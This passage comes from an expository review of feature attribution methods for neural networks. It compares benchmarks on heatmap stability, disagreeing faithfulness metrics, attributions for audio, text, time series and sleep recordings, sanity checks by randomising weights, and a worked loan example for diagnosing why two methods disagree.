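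A heatmap can also change when the photograph changes slightly and the prediction doesn't. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) rotated photographs by 15 degrees, shifted them by 20 pixels, brightened them, added noise or compressed them. They compared the heatmaps from before and after each change only if the predicted class stayed the same. The comparison covered four methods, four networks and about 70,000 images.

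Their stability score averages three measures. One is structural similarity, which compares local patterns in the two heatmaps. The others are a rank correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the Jaccard index of the 100 highest values. The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives these ranges over the four networks on ImageNet:

| Method | Rotation | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.73–0.78 | 0.82–0.92 |
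| IG | 0.47–0.50 | 0.61–0.77 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.47–0.49 | 0.57–0.63 |
| LIME | 0.37–0.41 | 0.47–0.57 |

We can learn almost nothing from the other three alterations, because they changed the predicted class of more than 99.9 per cent of the ImageNet photographs. That is odd, since noise changed fewer than a third of the predictions and compression is normally milder than heavy noise. Something may have gone wrong in preparing those altered copies.

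Grad-CAM has a clear lead, but much of it could come from its coarse heatmaps. On a typical convolutional network, Grad-CAM scores a seven-by-seven grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide when stretched over the photograph. A rotation of 15 degrees moves a point 50 pixels from the centre by 13 pixels, which is less than half the width of a cell but enough to move a single highlighted pixel completely off its original position. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar appear to compare the heatmaps without first rotating one back to match the other. If so, a pixel-level heatmap that followed the object perfectly would score badly.

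The rescaled rank correlation also makes weak results look moderate, because random rankings score 0.5 on it. IG's average of 0.603 on ImageNet corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of 0.21, while Grad-CAM's 0.966 corresponds to 0.93. (The averages in the main paper don't match those in the supplement, though Grad-CAM leads in both.)

### Why the metrics disagree as well

The comparisons so far show that heatmaps differ, but not which is better. Researchers grade heatmaps mainly with faithfulness metrics, which measure whether altering the image changes the model's output as the heatmap's scores imply. Two such metrics can rank the same heatmaps in opposite orders even if neither contains an error.

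Suppose a classifier's output is max(*a*, *b*) + 0.6*c*, where each letter stands for a region that counts as 1 when visible and 0 when removed. Regions *a* and *b* might be a dog's two ears, either of which is enough to recognise it. The full image gives 1.6. Two heatmaps rank the regions differently, and we remove the regions one at a time:

| Ranking, highest first | Outputs, removing the highest first | Outputs, removing the lowest first |
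|---|---|---|
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 1.6, 0.6, 0 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 1.6, 1.0, 0 | 1.6, 1.0, 0 |

If we remove the most important regions first, a good heatmap should make the output fall quickly, and the ranking *c*, *a*, *b* scores best. The ranking *a*, *c*, *b* scores best if we instead remove the least important regions first, when the output should stay high for as long as possible. The two tests disagree because one ear can substitute for the other, and photographs contain many regions that provide the same evidence.

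Gevaert and colleagues examined 13 metrics on eight datasets and found that the metrics seem to measure different properties of a heatmap. They built on an earlier study by Tomsett and colleagues, in which heatmaps' scores depended heavily on the order in which pixels were removed and on whether black or random noise replaced them.

The amount removed also matters, because a heavily altered photograph no longer resembles anything in the training data. Gevaert and colleagues therefore delete at most 15 per cent of the pixels. Some metrics instead insert pixels into a blank image. Inserting the top-ranked 15 per cent is the same as deleting the other 85 per cent, so insertion tests start with nearly blank images, while deletion tests start with nearly intact ones.

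Gevaert and colleagues also adapt Sensitivity-*n*, which removes random sets of *n* features and correlates the change in output with the sum of the removed scores. In a large photograph, any random thousand pixels contain much the same mix of important and unimportant ones, so the sums hardly vary and noise dominates the correlation. Their version removes whole segments instead, which separated signal from noise better on large images.

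The largest of these comparisons is LATEC, a benchmark by Klein and colleagues. It applies 17 attribution methods to flat images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (sets of points on the surface of an object), using three datasets and three networks for each type of input. Of its 20 metrics, 11 measure faithfulness, six measure robustness to small changes in the input, and three measure complexity, meaning how widely the attribution scores are spread. Klein and colleagues graded 50 heatmaps for each of 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and metric.

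On flat images, occlusion ranked 2nd of the 17 methods by the faithfulness correlation metric and 16th by the pixel flipping metric. Both metrics replace 224 values at a time with black. Faithfulness correlation chooses the values at random and measures how well their scores predict the size of the change in the model's output, while pixel flipping replaces the values in order of their scores.

Klein and colleagues then tested whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank significantly more than random rankings would. The metrics did so in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients (another name for GradientSHAP) and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27 per cent of cases for occlusion, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM). Random rankings would pass this test 10 per cent of the time.

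Agreement between metrics can also be misleading. The three complexity metrics ranked the methods almost identically, and all three rated Grad-CAM and related methods as complex, even though their heatmaps look among the simplest to a person. The metrics treat every pixel separately, so one compact blob of 1,000 pixels scores as more complex than 100 scattered specks.

Kowsar and colleagues report similar conflicts in a benchmark for a 2026 computer vision workshop. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, occlusion scored well when the metric restored whole regions of a blurred image and poorly when it inserted pixels in order. They also found robustness varied widely between methods, while infidelity, a faithfulness metric, hardly varied.

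Preprocessing may explain part of that contrast. Kowsar and colleagues first rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1, which discards the signs and units that the infidelity metric uses to predict changes in the output. It is also hard to accept their robustness result that Occlusion's heatmaps on ResNet-50 did not change at all when the input changed. They attribute this to the fixed sliding window, but the window was also fixed on the two other networks, where the heatmaps did change.

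### Do the rankings survive a change of network or dataset?

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* introduces the Meta-Rank benchmark to answer this question. The benchmark ranks eight attribution methods in 26 test cases, each combining one of four photograph collections, one of six convolutional networks and an order for removing pixels. The paper treats two rankings as strongly correlated if their rank correlation is above 0.8.

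| What changes | Comparisons with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal (highest or lowest scores first) | 0 of 9 |

For example, guided backpropagation is a version of saliency that discards negative signals passing back through the network. It did very well on ImageNet photographs with one network, but ranked third from last with the same network design trained on pictures of food. However, the rankings for a single network were nearly identical after 100, 150 and 200 passes through the training data.

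The cut-off of 0.8 is strict for eight methods. If one method moves four places and the four it passes each move one, the correlation falls to 0.76, so many of the rankings that failed the test may still have been broadly similar. There were no strong correlations at all between the two orders of removal, as the example with the dog's ears would lead us to expect.

Meta-Rank combines all 26 cases into one table. For each pair of methods, it takes the proportion *P* of cases that one method wins and computes ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). It then scores every method so that the differences between scores match these values as closely as possible. Gradient × input comes first with 2.32 and IG second with 2.07, which means gradient × input would beat IG in only about 56 per cent of cases. Saliency, which did best on two of the three kinds of data in ChaosMining, is fourth with −0.05, and IG would beat it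 in about 89 per cent of cases. The metric removes pixels to test their contribution, so it suits the top three methods, which all multiply by the input or its distance from a baseline.

Klein and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that rankings mostly carried over between datasets and networks within one kind of data. The main exceptions were Grad-CAM and its relatives, which depend on what a particular hidden layer has learned, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs different rules for transformers.

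Differences between the two benchmarks could explain both results. LATEC averages over many metrics, which reduces the influence of any single one. It also includes very different methods, and the few that rank low on every image collection raise the correlation between any two rankings. Meta-Rank's eight methods all use backward passes, so they are more closely matched. The broad division between good and bad methods may hold across image collections even if the order of the best ones changes.

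Gevaert and colleagues found, as Meta-Rank did, that results on one dataset do not necessarily hold on another. DeepSHAP did not always beat plain DeepLIFT, although it takes far more computing.

Kowsar and colleagues went beyond photographs. They tested 11 methods on ImageNet and ten collections of medical images, and the method with the best overall rank was different for each network:

- **ResNet-50:** SmoothGrad.
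- **ViT-Base,** a vision transformer: Grad-CAM, with SmoothGrad second from last.
- **CLIP,** a similar transformer trained to match pictures with captions: occlusion.

ViT-Base and CLIP have the same basic design, so a network's training, as well as its structure, may affect the ranking. The kind of picture mattered too. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average rank on ImageNet and the worst on CT scans.

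Their guide to choosing a method goes further than the data support. It recommends a method for each kind of medical image, but the recommendation for ultrasound is based on only one collection, with 156 test images. If six metrics ranked 11 methods at random, the best method's average rank would be about 4.0. The best methods on ultrasound had average ranks close to that, at 3.83, 3.67 and 4.00 on the three networks. The best methods on ImageNet averaged between 2.17 and 2.83, so those results are more likely to be real.

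LATEC shows the largest changes between kinds of data. For faithfulness, LIME had a median rank of 16 out of 17 on flat images, but the best average rank of 14 methods on point clouds. Klein and colleagues conclude that LIME doesn't suit inputs as large and complex as photographs, but their settings may instead explain the difference. They divided each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 196 patches for a picture 224 pixels square, and fitted LIME's linear model to only ten altered copies. For photographs they used lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to zero and, with ten copies, can score at most ten patches. For point clouds they used ridge regression, which can score every point. They tested whether the rankings held under other settings, but only for the five best methods.

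## What changes when the input is sound or another sequence?

A microphone records sound as a waveform, a long list of air-pressure readings called samples. Speech models usually receive 16,000 samples per second. If a one-second recording raises a model's output 10 points above its output for silence, a complete attribution method has to divide those 10 points among 16,000 samples, so the average score is only about 0.0006.

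Neighbouring audio samples, like neighbouring pixels, carry much the same information, so removing one changes almost nothing, and noise easily swamps such a small score. The waveform's zero crossings also affect the scores. A 200 Hz hum crosses zero 400 times a second, and with silence as the baseline, gradient × input and integrated gradients (IG) give scores near zero at every crossing. This produces fine stripes in the heatmap that come from the shape of the wave and don't show which moments mattered.

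A spectrogram is a coarser alternative. Software cuts the recording into short frames, often 20 milliseconds apart, and measures the strength of each frequency band in each frame. The result resembles a picture, with time on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical axis. Many models use a mel spectrogram, whose bands are spaced to match human hearing, usually on a logarithmic scale.

The scale affects IG even if the baseline is silence on both scales. Suppose one part of a recording is 40 decibels louder than another. Halfway along the straight line from silence to the waveform, everything is 6 decibels quieter and the gap is still 40 decibels. Halfway to the logarithmic spectrogram, the gap is only 20 decibels. IG therefore averages slopes over different sounds on the two scales.

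### One attribution, several readings

Here are the scores for a very short recording of the words "kitchen off", with two frequency bands and six frames:

| | "kitchen": 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | "off": 5 | 6 | Band total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Low band | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −4 | 3 | 10 |
| Frame total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 19 |

The highest single score is in the high band in frame 5, but that frame has the lowest total because the low band cancels most of that score. Across all frames, the low band has the higher total. Which word ranks first depends on how we pool the frame scores. "Kitchen" ranks first if we add them (12 against 7), and "off" ranks first if we average them (3.5 against 3).

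### Changing the features before scoring them

Pooling happens after a method has computed its scores. Another option is to describe the sound with different features from the start, as Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, do for sound, photographs and three-dimensional scans. A wavelet is a short, wave-like pattern. A wavelet transform writes a signal as a sum of such patterns at different positions and scales, and each coefficient gives the amount of one pattern. Their wavelet attribution method (WAM) treats the coefficients as the features. If $z=\mathcal W(x)$ is the list of coefficients and $z'$ the baseline, its version of IG is

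$$(z_j-z'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}f\Big(\mathcal W^{-1}\big(z'+\alpha(z-z')\big)\Big)\,d\alpha$$

For a signal of two samples, (3, 1), a model that computes x₁ − x₂ outputs 2. With a zero baseline, IG on the samples gives them scores of 3 and −1. The Haar wavelet, the simplest, replaces the samples with their average and their difference, each multiplied by a constant. IG on these features gives 0 to the average and 2 to the difference. Both attributions are complete, but only the wavelet scores make it obvious that the model responds to the change from one sample to the next.

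(Kasmi and colleagues state that completeness needs a smooth wavelet, which would rule out Haar. The inverse transform only adds up patterns multiplied by their coefficients, so it is linear and completeness holds for Haar too.)

One study compared two versions of WAM with four standard methods. Each method's score is the model's average prediction as features are added to a blank input, most important first, minus its average prediction as features are removed from the full input in the same order. Higher scores are better.

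| Method | Everyday sounds | Photographs | 3D medical scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.220 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.184 | 0.010 | −0.051 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.072 | 0.061 | −0.055 |
| Saliency | 0.066 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| WAM with IG | 0.176 | 0.370 | 0.098 |
| WAM with SmoothGrad | 0.197 | 0.350 | 0.070 |

Kasmi and colleagues print 0.264 for IG on sounds, but the two averages they report for it differ by 0.220.

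Among the four standard methods, IG leads on sounds, Grad-CAM on photographs and saliency on scans. However, the network also changes with the modality, and on scans, changing the network alone can change which method leads. SmoothGrad led on one network, Grad-CAM on another and saliency on a third. On photographs, Grad-CAM led on all four networks tested.

WAM's large lead on photographs may be due largely to the test. Adding a few coarse wavelets to a blank image produces a blurred version of the whole scene, while adding a few pixels produces scattered dots. On a different measure, which correlates the scores of removed features with the drop in the prediction, plain IG beat WAM with IG by 0.228 to 0.171 on average.

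For sound, Kasmi and colleagues also computed WAM's two versions from a mel spectrogram. On the everyday sounds, the SmoothGrad version scored 0.197 with wavelets and 0.009 with the mel spectrogram. On recordings of city noise the order reversed, with −0.076 for wavelets and 0.003 for the mel spectrogram. The wavelet heatmaps that scored worst on this measure scored best on another, which is how often the classifier kept its original prediction when it received only the highlighted part of a city recording. It did so 88 per cent of the time with the wavelet version and never with the mel version.

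The choice of wavelet, by contrast, made no difference on photographs, where three wavelets gave identical scores to eight decimal places. This is suspicious because different wavelets divide a photograph into different features, so removing the top tenth of those features should leave different pictures. The wavelet setting may not have taken effect in that test.

### Speech models trained nine times

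Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Interspeech 2025), tested whether each attribution method gives the same result on retrained copies of the same model. Their results don't directly show whether different methods, such as IG and saliency, agree on one network.

They further trained wav2vec2, a transformer already trained on large amounts of speech, for three separate tasks: identifying the speaker's gender, telling 40 speakers apart, and working out the action, object and location in a spoken command. They repeated the training nine times per task with different random seeds. Average accuracy was at least 99 per cent on every task, and the copies nearly always made the same predictions.

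For each of the 36 pairs of copies, Shen and colleagues measured what share of the top 20 per cent of features the two attributions had in common. This is feature agreement between models, with a chance level of about 0.2. They tested saliency, IG, LIME and ablation on three inputs:

- **Waveform.** The gradient methods scored every sample. LIME and ablation altered spans of 10 milliseconds, because smaller ones would have taken too much computing.
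- **Spectrogram.** An extra step in front of the network turned the spectrogram back into a waveform, so the network itself stayed the same.
- **Embedding.** This is the output of wav2vec2's early layers, which produce one list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds. Shen and colleagues kept these layers fixed, so all nine copies received identical embeddings.

Agreement was below 0.6 in most cases. IG was generally the most reliable method, but it stayed at or below 0.5 on most tasks. Its best result, for gender with embeddings, was about 0.7 but varied widely from pair to pair. LIME was often barely above chance. The choice of method generally mattered more than the choice of input.

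Shen and colleagues summed the scores within each frame and averaged them within each word, but neither made the methods reliable, even though pooling should partly cancel random errors. Removing or altering whole words from the outset, instead of pooling scores afterwards, did help. LIME and ablation then agreed much better across copies on the spoken commands, though less well for location than for action and object. They remained inconsistent on gender and speaker identity.

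Averaging the scores of small pieces can't show that a whole word matters if each piece scores zero. If the network can recognise a word with any 10 milliseconds missing, ablation in 10-millisecond steps gives every piece a score of zero, so the average is zero too, even though removing the whole word changes the prediction. When the network predicts a speaker's gender, removing a single word doesn't change the prediction, because gender is audible throughout the recording. Shen and colleagues also cite earlier work on recognising phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, in which LIME did better when it altered only a short stretch around the phoneme.

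The figures for words and for samples are not directly comparable, because a fifth of a four-word command is less than one word. If the software rounds this up to one word, two copies either agree completely or not at all, and random rankings agree a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues account for this by comparing every result with randomly shuffled scores.

A harder problem is their assumption that the nine copies rely on the same features because they start from the same network and make the same predictions. *The Attribution Impossibility* deals with the case where equally good models rely on different features. When clues to a speaker's identity are spread throughout a recording, two copies may well use different parts of it, and a correct method would then have to give them different scores. A method that highlighted the first fifth of every recording would show perfect agreement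 whichever parts the copies used.

### Channels and moments in a sleep recording

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP, the randomised version of IG, on the same network. The network detects arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings with dozens of channels, including brain activity, breathing and muscle tension. The researchers picked one arousal at random and explained it with both methods.

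The two methods ranked the channels almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Both placed muscle activity, abdominal breathing and left eye movement in the top three. They agreed far less about which moments mattered within a channel. The correlation over time was weak for most channels and moderate only for abdominal breathing.

Both results can be true because a channel's total, like the channel scores in ChaosMining, contains no information about timing. The channel ranking also adds up only positive scores above a threshold, while the timing correlation includes every score. At 256 readings per second, a one-minute window has 15,360 scores per channel. Much of the timing disagreement may therefore be about the order of moments with scores near zero.

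This may also explain why pulse puzzled Kraft and colleagues. DeepLIFT ranked pulse as the second most important channel across the whole dataset, but on this arousal the timing of its pulse scores matched GradientSHAP's less closely than for any other channel. Kraft and colleagues also list pulse among the channels that both methods rated less important for this arousal, so its scores there may have been too small to have a meaningful order.

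Both methods used random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one as the baseline, although many channels had been scaled from 0 to 1. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that this may create artefacts. An artefact shared by both methods would make their channel rankings agree more without making them more accurate.

The difference between channels and moments matters to the sleep specialists who use the software, because it shows them the ten highest-ranked channels and marks the relevant moments along each one. All eight specialists in the study called the explanations completely understandable, but if this arousal is typical, a different attribution method would have moved many of the marks and left the list of channels nearly unchanged.

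### Rankings of words in two kinds of network

Words are a more natural unit than samples, but they don't guarantee agreement. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared five attribution methods on a bidirectional LSTM, which reads text in both directions, and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. Two of the five datasets contained film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The other three contained pairs of sentences to classify, for example by whether one implied the other. Neely and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient to compare the methods' rankings of all the tokens in a text, for 500 texts per dataset and three trained copies of each network.

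The table gives the averages for one dataset of reviews (SST-2) and one of sentence pairs (SNLI).

| Methods | LSTM, reviews | LSTM, pairs | DistilBERT, reviews | DistilBERT, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| IG and GradientSHAP | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
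| LIME and IG | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

IG and DeepLIFT put 93 per cent of token pairs from a review in the same order on the LSTM, but only 52 per cent on DistilBERT, where chance would give about 50 per cent. The reviews and methods are the same in both cases, so this is strong evidence that agreement depends on the network. Krishna and colleagues used an LSTM when they found moderate agreement for news articles, so their result may not hold for other networks.

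Interactions between words probably explain much of the pattern. In a review, "dull" counts against a film almost regardless of the other words, but to decide whether one sentence implies another, a network has to compare words across the two. The LSTM for sentence pairs multiplies its summaries of the two sentences, and DistilBERT's attention layers multiply signals on every task. IG and DeepLIFT can therefore split the credit differently in both models.

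Estimation error is another likely cause of disagreement. GradientSHAP should nearly match IG when there is little noise, enough random samples and a shared baseline. The two agree closely on the LSTM with reviews, but their agreement is only 0.50 on DistilBERT. Sampling error can't explain the agreement of 0.05 between IG and DeepLIFT, because neither method uses random samples, although using too few steps could still have made IG inaccurate.

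Neely and colleagues point out that heatmaps can look alike even when their rankings are almost unrelated. Their example is a review that begins "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial". Nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", but the average coefficient was 0.01. The coefficient also depends on the order of the unimportant tokens. With the review's 15 tokens, including punctuation and two markers, two rankings that share the top token and are otherwise random would average only 0.13.

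The comparison also included scores based on attention weights, the numbers in a network that set how much each word draws on the others. These scores agreed weakly with every attribution method on both networks. The highest average agreement was 0.32, between attention and DeepLIFT on the LSTM with SNLI.

### Time series with a known relevant window

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as a heart trace or the readings from a wrist sensor. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, built series of 150 time steps of random noise and added a signal to each at a random position. The signal was a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In half the datasets, it was twice as strong in one class as in the other. In the rest, it lasted 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other.

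The researchers trained two convolutional networks on each of the eight datasets and compared the gradient, IG and ablation. To measure how well an attribution finds the window, they lower a threshold step by step through its scores and track precision and recall. The area under the resulting curve, *A*, has a chance level equal to the share of steps in the window, *p*, so they rescale it to

$$\frac{A-p}{1-p}$$

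which is 0 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

No method was reliably best. If we average the results over the two classes, the gradient came first in seven of the 16 combinations of dataset and network, IG in seven (one nearly tied with ablation) and ablation in two. The same method came first on both networks for only three of the eight datasets. The kind of data, the feature unit and the measure were the same throughout, so even a change in the shape of the signal or in the network can reorder the methods.

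On seven of the eight datasets, the methods also found the window better in the class with the stronger or longer signal. The answer key may be partly responsible. Suppose a network tells strong level shifts from weak ones by the height of the signal, and the baseline is the series average. In a series with a weak shift, the correct contributions of the raised values are negative, because higher values are evidence against the predicted weak class. If the scores keep their signs, a correct attribution ranks the window last and gets a poor result.

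Baer and colleagues ran a perturbation test, replacing the highest-scored steps and measuring the drop in the prediction. It mostly gave the opposite result, with better scores for the weaker or shorter signal on six of the eight datasets. In one case, ablation scored 0.31 at finding the window for weak sine waves and 0.68 for strong ones. The perturbation test, with zero as the replacement value, gave 0.56 for the weak waves and 0.23 for the strong ones. Across all series, the correlation between the two kinds of score ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

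Averages can also hide complete failures on single inputs. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) reports that altering the 15 per cent of time steps that DeepSHAP ranked highest lowered the model's score by 0.66 on average, a seemingly good result. In two of the four series shown, the top steps clustered on the relevant burst of waves and the score fell sharply. In the other two, the top steps were scattered across the series and the score barely moved. A small drop doesn't always mean the method failed, since the prediction for some series is very hard to change. Methods could all give the same result for the same model and sample, as Wei and colleagues write that they should, only if they all measured the same thing.

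Software limits can make attribution methods harder to compare on time series with several channels. Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, compared SHAP with dCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that scores each channel separately. Because of the available software, they had to use a different classifier for each method, so differences between the heatmaps may come from the classifiers. SHAP also scored ten segments per channel, while dCAM scored every time step.

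One study found a popular set of synthetic series unsuitable for testing time series methods. Each series has 20 channels of 100 steps, and the relevant values always occupy the same block of 10 channels by 10 steps. Because the block never moves, each series can be treated as a table row with 2,000 columns, and a linear classifier that ignores the order of the steps did particularly well.

Placing the signal at random, as Baer and colleagues did, removes that shortcut but may leave others. In *xaitimesynth*, a software package for building such tests, Baer (2026) warns that a network may learn accidental differences between the classes instead of the planted signal. Standardising each series separately can create such a difference. A level shift of 2 over 60 of the 150 steps increases the spread of the whole series more than a shift of 1 does. Dividing by that spread shrinks the background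 noise to a standard deviation of 0.71 in the class with the larger shift and 0.90 in the other. A network could then classify many series using the noise alone, and an attribution that highlighted the background would fail the test even though it correctly showed what the network used.

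## How can a disagreement be traced to the method or to the model?

Two attributions of one prediction can differ because the analysts explained different outputs, chose different baselines or stopped a calculation too early. They can also differ because the methods define importance differently, or because the model combines features in a way that the methods credit differently. An analyst can separate these causes by removing them one at a time and checking how much of the disagreement remains.

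Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods includes a short protocol for diagnosing a disagreement between two methods. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and score the same feature units, then compares what each method uses to represent an absent feature, and finally compares each method with a longer run of itself to measure approximation error. The analyst should report that the methods disagree only if the scores still differ. Two steps beyond this protocol help locate the cause. The analyst can repeat the comparison on a linear model, then change the real model while keeping everything else the same.

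### Five steps on one loan application

The loan applicant has an income of 8, a debt of 4, two years in the job and a score of 18. Suppose the lender also converts the score *f* into a probability of repayment, $1/(1+e^{-(f-20)/10})$, which is 0.45 for this applicant. One analyst applies integrated gradients (IG) to the score, with a zero baseline and only four steps. Another calculates Shapley values for the probability, with the average applicant (6, 2, 3) as the baseline.

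| Comparison | IG: income, debt, years | Shapley: income, debt, years |
|---|---|---|
| As the analysts ran it | 24, −16, 4 | 0, −0.19, −0.05 |
| 1. Both explain the score | 24, −16, 4 | 0, −8, −2 |
| 2. Both use a zero baseline | 24, −16, 4 | 30, −14, 2 |
| 3. IG takes 1,000 steps | 30, −16, 4 | 30, −14, 2 |
| 4. Both explain a linear model | 20, −16, 4 | 20, −16, 4 |
| 5. Both explain a model without the interaction | 30, −16, 4 | 30, −16, 4 |

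When both analysts explain the same output, the Shapley values are in points instead of probabilities, but their ranking doesn't change. The feature units already match because both analysts score the same three columns.

Matching the baselines has the largest effect. The attribution to income rises from 0 to 30, because the average applicant was also past the ceiling. If a method averages over many rows instead of using one baseline, the analyst must also check whether the method fills in absent columns with values from the whole table or, like conditional SHAP, only with plausible ones. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem showing that these two choices can give Shapley values that differ by any factor when features are perfectly correlated.

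Taking more steps recovers the 6 points of income that IG had missed. The Shapley values are already exact, because three columns have only six orders and the analyst can calculate all of them. With more columns, the analyst would sample the orders and repeat the sampling. If the same method with the same settings ranks the columns differently from run to run, the difference comes from the estimate.

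The linear model in the fourth step is 2.5 × income − 4 × debt + 2 × years. IG and Shapley values agree on it exactly, so their definitions alone don't make them disagree. Saliency returns the weights, so it ranks debt first instead of income. If two methods still disagree on a linear model after their outputs, baselines and numerical accuracy have been matched, the disagreement comes from their definitions.

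For the last step, the analyst explains

$$6\,\min(\text{income},5)-4\cdot\text{debt}+2\cdot\text{years}$$

This replacement gives the same score as the original model to anyone whose years in the job are no more than twice their debt. That includes our applicant, and the baseline score is still zero. But the two-point gap over debt and years disappears, so it must come from how the original model treats people with little debt. In the original, time in the job can only offset a loss caused by debt, so someone without debt gains nothing from it. In the replacement, every year adds 2 points.

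Nobody can edit a large network this neatly, but an analyst can instead train a second model that can't combine features, such as a sum of one curve per feature, on the same data. Retraining the original network with new random seeds also helps, but the new copies may rely on different features, as the retrained speech models may have done. The analyst should therefore compare the methods within each copy before comparing the copies.

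### Randomizing the model

The most drastic way to change only the model is to destroy what it has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for image methods based on this idea. In the parameter-randomization check, the experimenter replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time or cumulatively, and recomputes the heatmap. In the label-randomization check, the experimenter trains a network on shuffled labels, which leaves it no real pattern to learn. A heatmap that describes the network should change substantially in both checks.

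According to Sarpong and Commey's summary of the evidence, saliency, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and IG pass both checks, while guided backpropagation fails both. Elangovan and Ting compare guided backpropagation to an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture regardless of what the network has learned.

A network with one hidden layer of random weights shows how this can happen. Let its output be $\sum_j v_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x)$, where $w_j$ contains the incoming weights of unit *j* and $v_j$ is its outgoing weight. The two methods then compute

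$$\underbrace{\sum_{j\,:\,w_j\cdot x>0} v_j\,w_j}_{\text{gradient}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{\substack{j\,:\,w_j\cdot x>0\\ v_j>0}} v_j\,w_j}_{\text{guided backpropagation}}$$

Both sums include only units with $w_j\cdot x>0$, whose incoming weights tend to resemble the input. In the gradient, positive and negative outgoing weights cancel most of this resemblance. Guided backpropagation drops the negative ones, so the resemblance builds up. If the weights come from a bell curve centred on zero, then with enough units the heatmap approaches a scaled copy of the input. It looks sensible because it reproduces the picture, so we may learn very little about the network from its disagreement with an IG heatmap.

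Failing the checks is stronger evidence against a method than passing them is for it. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and output the results as scores. Changing the weights would change the scores, so the program would pass both checks even though its scores would not describe any feature.

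Even a failed weight-randomization check can result from the images or the similarity measure. Suppose gradient × input is applied to handwritten digits on a black background whose pixels have the value zero. Those pixels score zero whatever the weights are. If ink covers a fifth of the image and randomizing the weights completely reshuffles the ink pixels' scores, the rank correlation of the absolute scores is still 0.98 over the whole image, though it would be about zero over the ink alone. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat a result from these checks as evidence about one implementation, network and dataset, and leave it out of their table of the formulas' mathematical properties.

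### Who gets the credit for an interaction?

Most of the methods compared so far depend on the trained weights and still disagree. Sarpong and Commey argue that such a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path from baseline to input, and their other settings. But a disagreement between different rules can also reveal something about the model if we know how the rules differ. Taken literally, Sarpong and Commey's condition would rule out the two-point gap in the loan example as evidence about the model, because IG follows a straight line while Shapley values add one feature at a time. Yet that gap exists only because the model combines debt with years.

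To see what the gap reveals, we can split the model into main effects, which depend on one feature each, and interactions, which depend on several features together. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, write the split as

$$f(x)=g_0+\sum_j g_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} g_{jk}(x_j,x_k)+\dots$$

Each term contains only what the smaller terms leave unexplained. For the loan applicant, measured from zero, debt alone lowers the score by 16 points. Two years in the job alone change nothing. Together they lower the score by 12, so their interaction is worth +4. Income has a main effect of 30 and no interactions. The methods give income the same 30 points and treat the 4 points differently:

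| Method | Debt | Years | Treatment of the 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects only | −16 | 0 | left out |
| Shapley values | −14 | 2 | 2 to each column |
| IG | −16 | 4 | all to years |
| Ablation | −12 | 4 | 4 to each column |

IG gives all 4 points to years because of the particular path it takes here. In the product x₁x₂, it splits the interaction equally.

*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to compare three methods that average over a whole table. Partial dependence fixes one column and averages the model's output over the other columns, which leaves only the main effect. SHAP divides each interaction equally among the columns involved. Permutation importance, in the paper's version, replaces one column with values from other rows and measures the change in output, so every column involved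 gets the full interaction. The three must agree on a model without interactions, so if they disagree about individual predictions on the same reference data, the model must have interactions.

Their example is a model that returns x₀ when x₁ is at least zero, and x₂ otherwise. All the features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Exact calculation gives x₁ an importance of 0 by partial dependence, 0.04 by SHAP and 0.17 by permutation, where it ties with x₀ and x₂. All three numbers are correct. x₁ only selects which other feature counts, so all of its influence is interaction.

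### Explaining one region at a time

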